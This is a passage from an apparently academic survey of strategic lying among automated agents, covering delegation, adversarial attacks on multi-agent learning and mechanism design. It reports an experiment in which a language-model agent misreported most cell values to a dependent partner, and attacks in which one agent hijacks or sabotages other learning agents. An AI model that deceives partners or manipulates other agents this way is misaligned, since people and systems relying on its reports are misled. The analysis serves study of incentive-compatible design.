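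Both lies fail if the agents make what Zlotkin and Rosenschein call an all-or-nothing deal, in which a weighted coin decides who delivers everything. Let c₁ and c₂ be the costs of the two agents' declared tasks and C the cost of doing all of them in one round. Maximising the product gives the agents equal apparent gains, and agent 1 does the whole round with probability

p = ½ + (c₁ − c₂)/(2C).

If both postmen are honest, c₁ = c₂ = C = 6, so p is ½ and each expects to walk 3 miles, as before. Hiding the near letter lowers c₁ to 4 and p to ⅓. But agent 1 must still walk 2 miles to deliver the hidden letter whenever agent 2 does the round, so it expects to walk 3⅓ miles in total. Claiming the phantom letter raises both c₁ and C to 12, and p to ¾. Agent 1 still walks only 6 miles when it does the round, but it does the round more often, so it expects to walk 4½ miles. There is also a one-in-four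 chance that agent 2 does the round and asks for the letter that doesn't exist.

How far this protection extends depends on the cost function. Costs are subadditive if doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately, as in delivering letters on an arbitrary street map. They are concave if, in addition, a new task never adds more cost to a large set than to a smaller set inside it, as in querying a shared database. They are modular if the cost of two sets together is the sum of their costs minus the cost of the tasks they have in common, as in sending faxes, where each number dialed adds its cost only once.

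Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that, when two agents with concave costs use all-or-nothing deals, neither can gain from any lie or combination of lies. *The case of the lying postman* (1993) had already shown this for postmen whose streets form a tree. The formula for p shows why inventing a task doesn't help. If costs are concave, the invented task raises c₁ at least as much as C, so p cannot fall, and the liar is at least as likely to be assigned the whole round as without the lie.

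On a street map with loops, an invented task may raise the joint cost C without raising agent 1's own cost c₁. In one of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, agent 1's letters cost 6, agent 2's cost 4 and the joint round costs 7, so each gains 1.5 if both are honest. Suppose agent 1 declares a decoy letter for a house it would pass anyway. Its own cost stays at 6, but the joint round now appears to cost 9, and the probability p that agent 1 does the round falls from 9/14 to 11/18. Agent 1's true gain rises to 1.72 and agent 2's falls to 0.5. Part of agent 2's loss benefits nobody, because agent 2 sometimes walks 2 extra miles to deliver the decoy. Agent 1 doesn't need to know agent 2's tasks to tell this lie. If it knows that its own tasks cost more than agent 2's, a decoy along its existing route may help it and can never hurt it.

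The table shows which lies can benefit the agent that tells them. A pure deal is a fixed split of the tasks, and a mixed deal is a split plus a lottery over who takes which part.

| Costs | Type of deal | Hidden task | Phantom task | Decoy task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Pure | Can pay | Can pay | Can pay |
| Subadditive | All-or-nothing | Never pays | Never pays if the penalty is high enough | Can pay |
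| Subadditive | Mixed | Can pay | Never pays if the penalty is high enough | Can pay |
| Concave | Pure | Can pay | Can pay | Can pay |
| Concave | All-or-nothing | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |
| Concave | Mixed | Can pay | Never pays | Never pays |
| Modular | Pure | Can pay | Never pays | Never pays |
| Modular | All-or-nothing | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |
| Modular | Mixed | Can pay | Never pays | Never pays |

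All-or-nothing deals keep agents honest, but they use a lottery that leaves one agent with all the work. A firm with one small van may be unable to accept such a lottery, even if the odds are fair. The results also assume that the agents never get in each other's way and that each can complete its own tasks alone.

Many encounters are not like this. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein consider agents whose actions have side effects, such as a couple who both need the same car. Deals may then depend on what each goal is worth to the agent that pursues it. When two cars approach a crossing, their lanes show where they want to go but not how urgent their trips are. Agents have to declare this worth, so they again have a number to misstate. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare a "strict" mechanism for handling these declarations, which is more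 stable, with a "tolerant" one, which leads to more efficient deals.

### Agents that exchange signals while they learn

In all these examples, the agents declare something once and then make a deal. Agents that exchange information throughout training can mislead one another at every step. Sometimes an agent can take over a whole group without sending any false numbers.

In *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021) studied agents that learn to maximise their average reward while keeping their individual rewards private. Each agent estimates the team's reward function and the future reward to expect from each situation. At every step, it adjusts both estimates to fit its own reward, sends them to its neighbours and replaces them with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' estimates. Repeated averaging spreads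 information about everyone's rewards through the network, and each agent uses the resulting estimates to improve its policy.

The attacker in their study skips the averaging and learns only from its own reward, but it keeps sending out its estimates. Suppose three agents each hold a number. Two start at 0 and repeatedly replace their numbers with the average of all three, while the third stays at 10. The first two move to 3.3, then 5.6, then 7.0, and eventually approach 10. In the full algorithm, the honest agents also correct their estimates using their own rewards, but these corrections shrink over time and the averaging does not.

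Figura and colleagues prove that every agent's estimates converge to the attacker's, so the whole network ends up maximising the attacker's objective. The proof covers one attacker in a sufficiently connected network whose agents use linear estimates. Unlike agent 2, which had to exaggerate to win the choice between X and Y, the attacker can win while reporting its estimates accurately, because the honest agents move their estimates toward the attacker's and it never moves its own toward theirs.

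*PIMbot* (Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues, 2023) attacked LIO, Yang and colleagues' method for learning incentives. The experiments used simulated robots in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in two- and four-robot versions of Escape Room, the game with the lever and the door.

One of their attackers still sends incentives but ignores those it receives. It got the highest possible individual reward in every run. Training also settled sooner, after about 12,500 episodes instead of 20,000 with two robots and 10,500 instead of 14,000 with four, probably because the other robots have less to work out when incentives can't persuade one of them to pull the lever. The robots still completed the task, but the attacker never had to take the penalty for pulling the lever.

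Another attacker sends its partners a large constant reward whatever they do, so they can't learn from it which actions the attacker wants, as they could from an honest incentive. The reward was so large that it swamped every other reward. The recipients had almost nothing left to learn from, and the success rate fell sharply. This attack sabotages the group without any obvious benefit to the attacker, so it matters more to designers who fear malicious participants than to those who expect merely selfish ones.

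### A language model that misreports values

Language-model agents can mislead a partner without an attack algorithm. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had two agents act as drones exploring a grid whose cells were each worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points. In every round, a coordinator sent agent 1 a set of target cells with their true values. Agent 1 passed the targets on to agent 2, which couldn't see the map and had no other source of information. Agent 2 picked a cell, and then agent 1 picked one of the rest.

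Huang and colleagues gave both agents two objectives in strict order, to maximise the team's total score first and their own score second. Over eight trials of four rounds each, agent 1 reported 128 values and misreported 72 of them, or 56.2%. The rate ranged from 37.5% to 75% across trials. The most common changes were small, from 2 to 1 or from 1 to 2.

One trial shows how agent 1 benefited. In the first round, it reported a cell worth 2 as worth 0 and a cell worth 1 as worth 2. Agent 2 chose the cell worth 1, and agent 1 took the one worth 2. In all four rounds, agent 2 chose a cell worth 1 that agent 1 had reported as worth 2.

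These lies didn't reduce the team's score. The two best cells in each round were worth 2 and 1, and the agents collected both. Had agent 1 been honest, agent 2 would presumably have taken the 2 and left the 1, for the same total. Agent 1's instructions therefore rewarded lying in this trial, since the lies raised its own score without lowering the team's. The instruction to put the team first didn't protect agent 2, because it applied only to the agents' combined score and not to how they divided it.

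Huang and colleagues describe the deception as a calibrated response to the two objectives, which fits many of the reports but not all. In the last round of the same trial, agent 1 reported a hazard worth −1 as worth 1, which could have lost the team points if agent 2 had gone there. The experiment had no version in which agent 1 cared only about the team, so it can't distinguish lies told for gain from mistakes. Agent 1 was misreporting facts about the world rather than its own objective, but the incentive is the same as in the earlier examples, because in each case a false report led to a choice the liar preferred.

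Another of their experiments suggests why an agent might misstate its objective in self-defence. A supplier and a purchaser negotiated a price, and in some runs the supplier knew the most that the purchaser would pay. When production cost 70 and the purchaser's ceiling was 150, a supplier that knew the ceiling captured up to 68% of the possible gains, which corresponds to a price of about 124 instead of the midpoint of 110. When production cost 40 and the ceiling was 120, it captured up to 56%. Giving the supplier less information had erratic effects, and in one condition the two sides almost never reached a deal. Still, a purchaser that expects to pay more if the supplier knows its ceiling has a reason to declare a lower one.

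## Why would an owner give an agent a false objective?

A purchaser can hide its price ceiling from a supplier by misleading its own agent. Suppose it would pay up to 150 but tells the agent that the ceiling is 120. The agent then refuses any higher price, and a supplier that inspects its objective finds a ceiling of 120. If production costs 70 and the two sides split the difference, the price is 95 instead of 110. The agent would pass any inspection because it isn't lying, but it no longer pursues its principal's interest. The risk is that if production costs 130, the agent turns down a deal that would have benefited both sides.

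An owner can have innocent reasons for giving an agent a false objective. As Kolumbus and Nisan note, AI researchers have long known that a learning agent sometimes achieves more when its designer gives it a reward that differs from the true goal. When several agents learn together, a false objective can also help its owner by changing what the other agents do.

### The game between the owners

In Kolumbus and Nisan's model from the first section, each agent optimizes for the type its owner declares, but the owner's payoff depends on its true type. The agents play the same game repeatedly using no-regret algorithms, and each owner receives its average true payoff. Choosing what to declare is therefore a game between the owners, which Kolumbus and Nisan call the "meta-game". The meta-game is "manipulation-free" if it is a Nash equilibrium for every owner to declare its true type.

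An owner might give its agent a false objective to influence the other agents, which are also learning and respond to what the agent does. A no-regret agent never rewards or punishes another agent to influence it on its own, so the owner has to create that influence through the choice of objective. The no-regret guarantee takes the others' play as given, so it doesn't show that giving the agent the owner's true objective is best.

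The table shows a small example from Kolumbus and Nisan, with the row player's payoff first. The column player's payoffs are one set that fits their reported results.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

Bottom is better for the row player whatever the column player does, so if both owners are honest, the row agent learns to play bottom, the column agent learns to reply with left, and each owner gets 2. The row player's owner would do better if the column agent played right, but it prefers right only when the row agent plays top more than half the time.

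Now the row player's owner declares that top-left is worth 5 instead of 1. Its agent prefers top against left and bottom against right, while the column agent prefers right against top and left against bottom. From every combination of actions, one agent wants to move, so the only equilibrium is mixed, and the agents' average play approaches it. The column agent must play left with the probability q that makes the row agent indifferent:

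5q + 3(1 − q) = 2q + 4(1 − q), so q = ¼.

The row agent plays top half the time. On the true payoffs, its owner averages 1.5 when the column agent plays left and 3.5 when it plays right, or 3 overall if the owner truthfully declares 5. If the owner declares c instead, the column agent plays left with probability q = 1/(c − 1), and the owner averages 3.5 − 2/(c − 1), which gets closer to 3.5 as the owner exaggerates more.

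The column player's owner can then gain by lying too. If it declares that top-left is worth 3.9 instead of 3, its agent has little reason to prefer right to left when the row agent plays top. The row agent must now play top about 91% of the time to keep the column agent indifferent. As both lies grow more extreme, the agents almost always play top and right, so the row player's owner gets nearly 3 and the column player's owner nearly 4, compared with 2 each if both were honest.

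The row player's lie works as a commitment. In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy and the follower replies to it. If the row player led and committed to playing top slightly more than half the time, the column player would reply with right, and the row player would earn almost 3.5, the limit above. A selfish agent given its true payoffs cannot keep this commitment, because it always earns more by playing bottom. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if a player has a dominant strategy but would do better as a leader, its owner gains by misreporting, as long as the agent accepts a wide enough range of declarations. The owner can declare payoffs that make the desired commitment dominant.

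In the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma, an owner gains nothing by lying if the other owner is honest. The honest owner's agent defects whatever happens, so an owner who committed to cooperate would get 0 instead of 1.

### Two firms that understate their costs

Lying hurts both owners in Kolumbus and Nisan's second example, a Cournot competition. Two firms choose quantities q₁ and q₂ to produce, and the market sets the price at 1 − q₁ − q₂. Each unit costs either firm ½ to make. If both owners declare honestly, each agent learns to produce 1/6, the price is 2/3, and each firm earns 1/36.

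Suppose firm 1 tells its agent that a unit costs only 3/8. The agent produces 1/4, which would be too much if firm 2's agent kept its production the same. But firm 2's agent responds to the lower price by cutting its production to 1/8. Firm 1's true profit rises to 1/32, while firm 2's falls to 1/64.

Firm 2 has the same incentive, and in the equilibrium of the meta-game both firms declare a cost of 2/5. Each agent then produces 1/5, the price falls to 3/5 and each firm earns 1/50. The table shows the profits in thousandths, with firm 1's first.

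| | Firm 2 declares ½ (true) | Firm 2 declares 2/5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 declares ½ (true)** | 27.8, 27.8 | 17.8, 31.1 |
| **Firm 1 declares 2/5** | 31.1, 17.8 | 20.0, 20.0 |

This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, with honesty as the cooperative choice. The lies benefit the firms' customers, who get more of the product at a lower price.

If one firm has much lower costs than the other, it can take over the market by giving its agent a false cost. Suppose the true costs are 0.3 and 0.6. If both firms declare them honestly, both agents produce and firm 1 earns 0.111. If firm 1 declares 0.2 instead, its agent produces so much that the price falls to 0.6. Firm 2's agent cannot make a profit at that price, so it stops producing, and firm 1 earns 0.12. In this model, honesty is stable only when at most one firm would produce under the true costs.

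### Bidding agents

Even when an auction's rules make it best for people to bid honestly, it may not be best for them to tell their bidding agents the truth. In a second-price auction for a single item, a person does best to bid what the item is worth to them. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) analyzes repeated auctions in which two agents that use exponential weights bid on people's behalf.

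Suppose the declared values are 1 and 0.5. The high-value agent soon learns to bid above 0.5 and then wins every time. The low-value agent now earns zero whatever it bids, so it has nothing more to learn and keeps bidding anywhere between 0 and 0.5. Its bid sets the price the winner pays, which averaged about 0.27 in the simulations, well below the 0.5 that honest human bidders would produce.

An owner who values the item at only 0.4 can exploit this. If the owner declares 0.4 and the rival declares 0.5, the owner's agent almost always loses. If the owner declares 1, the agent almost always wins, pays about 0.27 and makes a profit of about 0.13 per auction. The item then goes to the bidder that values it less, and the seller gets 0.27 instead of the 0.4 that truthful bids would bring.

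The rival can exaggerate too. Kolumbus and Nisan find a range of equilibria in which one owner declares the highest possible value and the other declares a value low enough for the winner to profit. They see no natural way to predict which owner will take which role. The result also depends on how the agents learn. In an earlier model by other researchers, agents that first spent a long time bidding at random did learn to bid their declared values.

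In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so a person should bid less than the item is worth. Owners who bid through learning agents do best to tell them the true value, because the agents learn to lower the bids themselves. If play settles, the agent with the higher declared value wins and pays roughly the other's declared value. The owners therefore face the same prices as in a second-price auction with truthful bids. If an owner valued the item at 0.4 but declared 1, and its rival declared 0.5, the owner would win at 0.5 and lose 0.1 each time.

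The proof covers two "mean-based" agents, which rarely choose bids that have done clearly worse than others so far, and assumes that their play converges. Other no-regret algorithms can reach different outcomes. Honest reporting also stops being the best strategy if the auction sells two advertising slots at once, one of which attracts half as many clicks as the other. If the two owners value clicks equally, then in equilibrium one exaggerates its value as much as possible and the other understates its value somewhat. The owners together keep 89% of the total value, and the seller's share is 11%, compared with 31% when both owners are honest.

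### Why small distortions usually pay

Economists studied the same problem, which they call strategic delegation, long before learning agents, with managers or lawyers instead of programs. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) explains why choosing a delegate whose preferences differ from your own is so often profitable.

Let ε measure how far the delegate's objective departs from the owner's. Each value of ε leads to equilibrium actions x₁(ε) for the delegate and x₂(ε) for the opponent. The owner's true payoff π₁ changes with ε at the rate

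(∂π₁/∂x₁)x₁′ + (∂π₁/∂x₂)x₂′.

At ε = 0 the delegate is maximising π₁, so ∂π₁/∂x₁ is zero and so is the first term. A slight distortion of the owner's own behaviour therefore barely lowers its payoff. The second term, which comes from the opponent's response, is usually not zero, so a small distortion in one direction or the other raises the owner's payoff. In the Cournot example, if firm 1 declares a cost of 0.49 instead of 0.50, its rival produces about 0.0033 less. The rival's reduction raises firm 1's profit by about 2%, while firm 1's own overproduction lowers it by far less.

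Heifetz and colleagues prove that some distortion of a delegate's objective benefits its owner in almost every game with continuous actions, and for almost every kind of distortion. Their main result assumes that the opponent can observe the delegate's objective. No-regret agents adapt to one another's play over many rounds, which can have the same effect as observing one another's objectives.

One distortion Heifetz and colleagues consider is a weight on the other player's payoff, which makes the delegate altruistic if positive and spiteful if negative. This is loss mixing, but the owner chooses it for selfish reasons. In the Cournot game, a firm gains from a slightly spiteful agent because spite makes the agent produce more, and the rival responds by producing less.

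Firms that compete on price have the opposite incentive. Suppose two firms sell similar products that cost nothing to make, and each sells 1 − p + q/2 units, where p is its own price and q is the other firm's. Honest agents charge 0.67, and each firm earns 0.444. If a firm pretends to have a production cost, its agent charges more, and the other agent responds by charging more too. In the equilibrium of the meta-game, both firms declare a cost of 1/11, their agents charge 0.73, and each firm earns 0.463, at their customers' expense. A slightly altruistic agent would help its owner in the same way.

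An owner can also leave its agent's objective unchanged and distort the agent's beliefs about the opponent. In *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, Heller and Winter (2020) study players who have the correct objectives but systematically misjudge what the other side is doing, and show that such errors can persist because they benefit the player who makes them. Inspecting the agent's objective would not reveal the distortion. They also find, consistent with the two examples above, that efficient outcomes are easier to support when each player responds to a higher action by raising its own, as with prices, than when it responds by lowering its own, as with quantities. Distorted beliefs change nothing in a game where either player has a dominant action, but distorted payoffs can, as when a false payoff made the row agent in the two-by-two example abandon its dominant action.

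### Which objectives spread

Owners may arrive at false objectives without working any of this out, for instance by copying the declarations that have earned the most. Economists who study the evolution of preferences use models of this kind, in which preferences determine behaviour, behaviour determines material payoffs, and preferences that bring higher payoffs become more common.

*Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) summarises a central result from Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) on populations whose members meet at random. If everyone can see everyone else's preferences, only efficient outcomes can survive. If nobody can, self-interested behaviour is robust, because unusual preferences then do not affect how others respond.

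The argument for efficiency relies on what economists call a secret handshake. Suppose everyone in a population plays the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section and always defects. A few newcomers arrive who cooperate when they recognise one another and defect otherwise. Against the defectors they get 1, the same as the defectors get against each other. If each newcomer recognises the other with probability p when two of them meet, each expects 1 + 3p − p², which is more than 1 for any p above zero (1.29 at p = 0.1). The newcomers therefore do better on average than the defectors and spread.

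Cooperation lasts only if the cooperators are hard to exploit. An owner could declare that mutual cooperation is worth 5.01 instead of 3, slightly more than the 5 for defecting against a cooperator. Its agent then prefers to cooperate only if the other agent cooperates at least 99% of the time. If the other owner declares its true payoffs, both agents defect and get 1 each. If both owners make the same false declaration, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium for their agents and gives each owner 3. Neither owner could earn more than about 3.02 by switching to another declaration. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, as in the Stag Hunt, so the agents may fail to cooperate.

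This helps explain why the Cournot owners both lost by lying. They could declare only a cost, and no cost makes an agent limit production only if the other does too. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya allowed every possible preference, including conditional ones. Owners who can enter only a single number may therefore be stuck in a contest that they could avoid if the interface accepted more complex preferences.

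Efficiency is less certain when the two sides come from separate groups, such as buyers and sellers. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) shows that when individuals almost always see one another's preferences, an outcome can survive even if another would help one side without hurting the other. Only outcomes that could be improved for everyone at once are sure to disappear. The paper also gives an example of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual defection is unstable if there is any chance, however small, that individuals observe each other's preferences.

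### Feigned preferences

An agent can therefore gain by looking like a conditional cooperator and then defecting. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models the ability to deceive as evolving along with preferences. Each individual has a level of sophistication, and higher levels require more resources. When two individuals with different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. If it succeeds, it sees the other's preferences and can make the other believe anything about what it will do. If it fails, or if the two have the same level, they see each other's preferences correctly.

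Heller and Mohlin find that in almost all games only efficient outcomes can be stable, even if deception is easy and has a low cost, because individuals at the same level still recognise one another. But with deception, efficient outcomes may also be unstable, and then the population never settles. If players can punish a partner, an efficient outcome is stable when the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception, and unstable when it is larger. The effective cost is the cost of a higher level divided by the chance that someone at that level deceives someone at the lowest level, using whichever higher level gives the smallest ratio.

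In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, defecting against a cooperator brings an extra 2. Suppose there is one higher level, which costs 0.5. Cooperation is stable if deception at that level succeeds a fifth of the time, because the effective cost is then 2.5, but it breaks down if deception succeeds half the time, because the effective cost falls to 1. Hunting together in the Stag Hunt is stable in either case, since nobody gains by deviating. For owners of learning agents, the cost of deception would include whatever it takes to show others one objective and train the agent on another.

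Individuals in these models can't choose whom they meet, but Wang and Wu let them choose, which helps cooperation even when preferences are invisible. Purely selfish types can do badly because they get stuck in inefficient play, and types that care only about the total payoff can do badly because they accept unfair shares of it. When preferences are private, the types that still prevail are "parochial", meaning that they value only interactions with their own type and maximise the joint payoff within those. A parochial type has no reason to stay with a partner of another type, so individuals end up matched with their own type. Agents with such preferences would cooperate fully within their group and have no concern for anyone outside it.

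### A follower that misleads a learning leader

An owner can also use a false objective to mislead an opponent that is trying to learn the true one. Suppose the row player in the two-by-two example can commit to a strategy but doesn't know the column player's payoffs. It tries different probabilities of playing top to find where the column player switches from left to right. An honest column player switches when that probability is ½. The row player then commits to playing top slightly more than half the time, which gives it almost 3.5 and the column player about 2.5.

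The follower does better if it behaves as though top-left were worth 3.9 to it instead of 3. It then switches to right only when the leader plays top at least 91% of the time. The leader learns this false threshold and commits to playing top 91% of the time, which gives the leader about 3.1 and the follower about 3.7. Gan, Xu and colleagues called this tactic "imitative follower deception" in the title of a 2019 paper, because the follower imitates a player with different payoffs. The same trick may work on a learner that fits a model to its opponent's behaviour to shape that behaviour, as some of Foerster and colleagues' agents did.

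The follower loses payoff by deceiving the leader only while the leader is experimenting. For example, when the leader tries playing top 70% of the time, the follower has to play left to keep up the deception, which gives it 2.7 instead of the 3.1 it would get from right. Once the leader has committed to playing top 91% of the time, right is the follower's best reply under both its true and false payoffs, so its play from then on doesn't reveal the lie. The follower gains overall if the experiments are short compared with the play that follows. The leader can increase the follower's loss by experimenting for longer, but it then spends more rounds on strategies that are worse for itself.

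## Can rules make honest disclosure the best choice?

Agent 2 could change the choice between X and Y by exaggerating because there was no penalty for a false report. Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with creating rules under which agents do not benefit from such lies. A mechanism collects a message from each agent and turns the messages into an outcome, often with payments. In a direct mechanism, each agent's message is a declaration of its type, which may be false.

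Incentive compatibility has a strong and a weak form. A mechanism is strategy-proof, the strong form, if honesty is best for each agent whatever the others report. It is Bayesian incentive compatible, the weak form, if honesty is best for each agent on average when the others are honest and everyone holds the same correct beliefs about how likely each type is.

### The revelation principle

Agents could settle on an outcome by haggling, bidding or exchanging messages for days. The revelation principle lets a designer ignore nearly all of these possibilities, because for any equilibrium of any mechanism, some direct mechanism produces the same outcomes and has honesty as an equilibrium.

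The proof puts a layer between the agents and the original mechanism. Suppose an agent of type t sends the message m(t) in the original equilibrium. Agents now declare a type to the layer, which sends the corresponding message for them. If an agent of type t declares t′, the layer sends m(t′). The agent could have sent m(t′) itself in the original mechanism, but it would not have gained, because m(t) was its best message. So it has no reason to declare t′.

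For example, when two bidders in a first-price auction have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, each bids half its value in equilibrium. If a layer bids half of each declared value on the bidders' behalf, a bidder with a value of 0.8 can declare 0.8, and the layer will bid 0.4.

The principle is most useful for proving impossibility results. If no direct mechanism can reach a goal with honest agents, no other protocol can. But the principle assumes that agents always find their best strategy, and it preserves only the chosen equilibrium. The dissertation chapter *Mechanism Design* notes that the new mechanism may have other equilibria.

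Learning agents that act on their owners' declarations resemble such a layer, except that they adjust to one another, which is how the owners in the previous section gained from false declarations. The layer's message for agent 2 depends only on what agent 2 declared, so a lie by agent 1 cannot change it.

### Charging agents for their effect on others

William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the best-known strategy-proof rule between 1961 and 1973. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism picks the outcome with the highest reported total, and then charges each agent the amount by which its presence makes the others worse off:

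payment = the others' best total without the agent − the others' total at the chosen outcome.

When all three agents report honestly, X beats Y by 5 to 4. X is worth nothing to agents 2 and 3, and Y is worth a combined 4, so they would have chosen Y without agent 1. Agent 1 therefore pays 4 and gains 1 overall. Agents 2 and 3 pay nothing because they did not change the outcome.

Now suppose agent 2 reports 6 instead of 3, so that Y wins by 7 to 5. Without agent 2, X would have won, and the other agents would have got a total of 5. Under Y they get 1. Agent 2 pays the difference, 4, for an outcome worth 3 to it, so lying leaves it 1 worse off.

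The general argument is short. If the mechanism chooses outcome o, agent i ends up with

uᵢ(o) + Σⱼ rⱼ(o) − hᵢ,

where uᵢ is its true value, the sum runs over the other agents' reports rⱼ, and hᵢ is the others' best total without agent i. Agent i cannot influence hᵢ. It therefore does best when the mechanism picks the outcome that maximises the first two terms, and the mechanism does exactly that if agent i reports uᵢ truthfully. This holds whether or not the others are honest.

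Like loss mixing, the payment gives each agent a stake in the others' objectives, but the stake is in money that reaches the principal. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that the same formula is used in cooperative reinforcement learning as the "difference reward", the team's total minus what it would have been without the agent. Designers there use it to reduce noise in each learner's gradient, not to keep agents honest.

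Strategy-proofness protects only against agents that lie alone. If agents 2 and 3 both report 6 for Y, Y wins by 12 to 5. Y would still win 6 to 5 if either report were removed, so agents 2 and 3 override agent 1's preference without paying anything.

### Why the money has to leave the group

Agent 1's payment of 4 goes to an outsider, which seems wasteful, but splitting it between agents 2 and 3 would reward agent 2 for misreporting. If agent 2 reported 3.9 instead of 3, X would still win, by 5 to 4.9, but agent 1 would pay 4.9 and agent 2's half would rise from 2 to 2.45.

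Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1977 that if agents may have any valuations, no mechanism can be strategy-proof, always choose the outcome with the highest total value, and always have payments that sum to zero. In that case, a group of agents that disclose their objectives has to give up at least one of these properties.

A rule that Ruggiero Cavallo proposed in 2006 returns part of the payments to the agents and calculates each agent's rebate only from the others' reports. In an auction with n bidders, each bidder receives 1/n of the second-highest bid among the others. With bids of 9, 6 and 3, the winner pays 6, the rebates are 1, 1 and 2 respectively, and only 2 leaves the group.

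It can also give up some efficiency. Agent 3 could give up its say in the choice and collect the payments instead. Agents 1 and 2 would then choose X by 5 to 3, and agent 1 would pay 3 to agent 3. No money would leave the group, and nobody would gain by lying. However, if Y were worth 3 to agent 3, Y would be worth more in total, 6 to 5, and the group would still choose X.

Finally, the group can settle for Bayesian incentive compatibility. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published a mechanism with this property in 1979, and Kenneth Arrow found it independently. It pays each agent the total value that the others can expect given its report, averaging over their possible types instead of using their actual reports. The mechanism is efficient and budget-balanced. But according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), some agents would rather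 stay out once they know their own types, so it works only if participation is compulsory.

### Choosing without payments

Many agents have no way to make payments. Two robots that share a corridor, for example, may have no common currency, and their owners may not want to open an account for every encounter. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem limits which strategy-proof rules are possible without payments. It applies when there are at least two agents and at least three possible outcomes, and agents may rank the outcomes in any order. Any deterministic strategy-proof rule under which every outcome can win is then a dictatorship, which always picks one fixed agent's favourite outcome.

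Each condition suggests a way to avoid the problem, but all of them have drawbacks. With only two options, majority voting is strategy-proof, but it ignores how strongly the agents care and would choose Y over X.

Another way is to restrict the objectives that agents may declare. Suppose three agents jointly set a number z, and their losses are z², (z − 0.2)² and (z − 1)². The total loss is lowest at the average of their preferred values, 0.4, but taking the average rewards exaggeration, as in the earlier two-agent example. Taking the median instead gives 0.2, and agent 3 cannot raise it by reporting a larger number. Under the median rule, no agent can gain by misreporting if every agent has one preferred value and likes other values less the further they are from it in either direction. However, the total loss is 0.68 at the median, compared with 0.56 at the average.

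The third option is a lottery. The group can draw one agent at random and adopt its favourite outcome, which gives nobody a reason to lie. Allan Gibbard showed in 1977 that every strategy-proof lottery is a mixture of rules under which only one agent can affect the outcome and rules under which only two outcomes are possible. Agents that want to combine unrestricted objectives over three or more outcomes without payments must accept these crude rules or tolerate misreports.

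### Trade between two agents

The theorem of Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, from 1983, covers a case in which payments are possible and the standard of honesty is only the weaker, Bayesian one. A seller owns an item and a buyer may want it. Each privately knows what it is worth to them, the two values are independent, and their possible ranges overlap, with every value in each range possible. No mechanism can then have all four of these properties:

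- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and only then.
- No money comes from outside or leaves.
- Honesty is an equilibrium.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part.

Under VCG payments, the buyer would pay the seller's value w and the seller would receive the buyer's value v, so someone else would have to subsidize the difference. If both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected subsidy is 1/6, equal to the expected gain from trade.

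Without a subsidy, the parties miss some good deals. Suppose both name a price at the same time and, if the buyer's is higher, trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for 2w/3 + ¼ and the buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12 (except at extreme values, where no trade is possible). If the item is worth 0.5 to the seller and 0.7 to the buyer, the seller asks for 0.58, the buyer offers 0.55 and they don't trade. In this equilibrium, they trade only if v exceeds w by at least ¼. Only 56% of the worthwhile trades go through, but the parties still realise 84% of the possible gains because the missed trades would have gained them little.

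No mechanism that meets the other conditions can do better on average. But the parties may do much worse. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the same procedure has infinitely many other equilibria, with gains ranging from this maximum down to zero.

A seller with a private cost and a buyer with a private price ceiling should therefore expect some of their deals to fail, unless an outsider subsidises them or they had to commit before learning their values. The theorem does not apply if the ranges of possible costs and price ceilings don't overlap. If everyone knows that production costs less than 100 and that the buyer would pay more than 120, a fixed price of 110 always works, and nobody has to disclose anything.

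Trading of this kind becomes more efficient as the number of buyers and sellers grows. But when a shared project needs everyone's consent, a larger group makes it harder to fund, and the chance of funding it can fall towards zero even if everyone knows that all could gain. According to research cited by the Academy, English villages drained their marshland earlier than French ones because French villages required unanimous consent.

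### Agents that are still learning what they want

The classical theorems assume that an agent knows its type and declares it once. But a learning agent may discover an outcome's value only after receiving it, and today's decision may change which outcomes are available tomorrow.

*Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments* (Leon and Etesami, 2025) extends VCG payments to an endless series of auctions in a changing market. Bidders learn their values when they receive goods, and the seller does not know in advance how its allocations affect the market. To calculate a bidder's payment, the seller must estimate how well the other bidders would have done in the long run under an allocation policy it never used. The algorithm therefore randomises its allocations enough to explore the whole market. It changes policy only at the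 end of increasingly long episodes, then waits for the market to settle.

With high probability, the learned mechanism is efficient, truthful and individually rational, but only approximately. The proof also assumes that any market state can follow any other in a single step, which is true of few real markets. Without resets, a dishonest bidder can steer the market into a bad region, and the algorithm may take many rounds to bring it back.

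*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) also has the rule-maker learn while it collects reports, but assumes that agents care only about their reward in the current round. An agent that also cares about later rounds might accept a small loss now to teach the rule-maker something false, like the follower in the previous section that deceived a learning leader.

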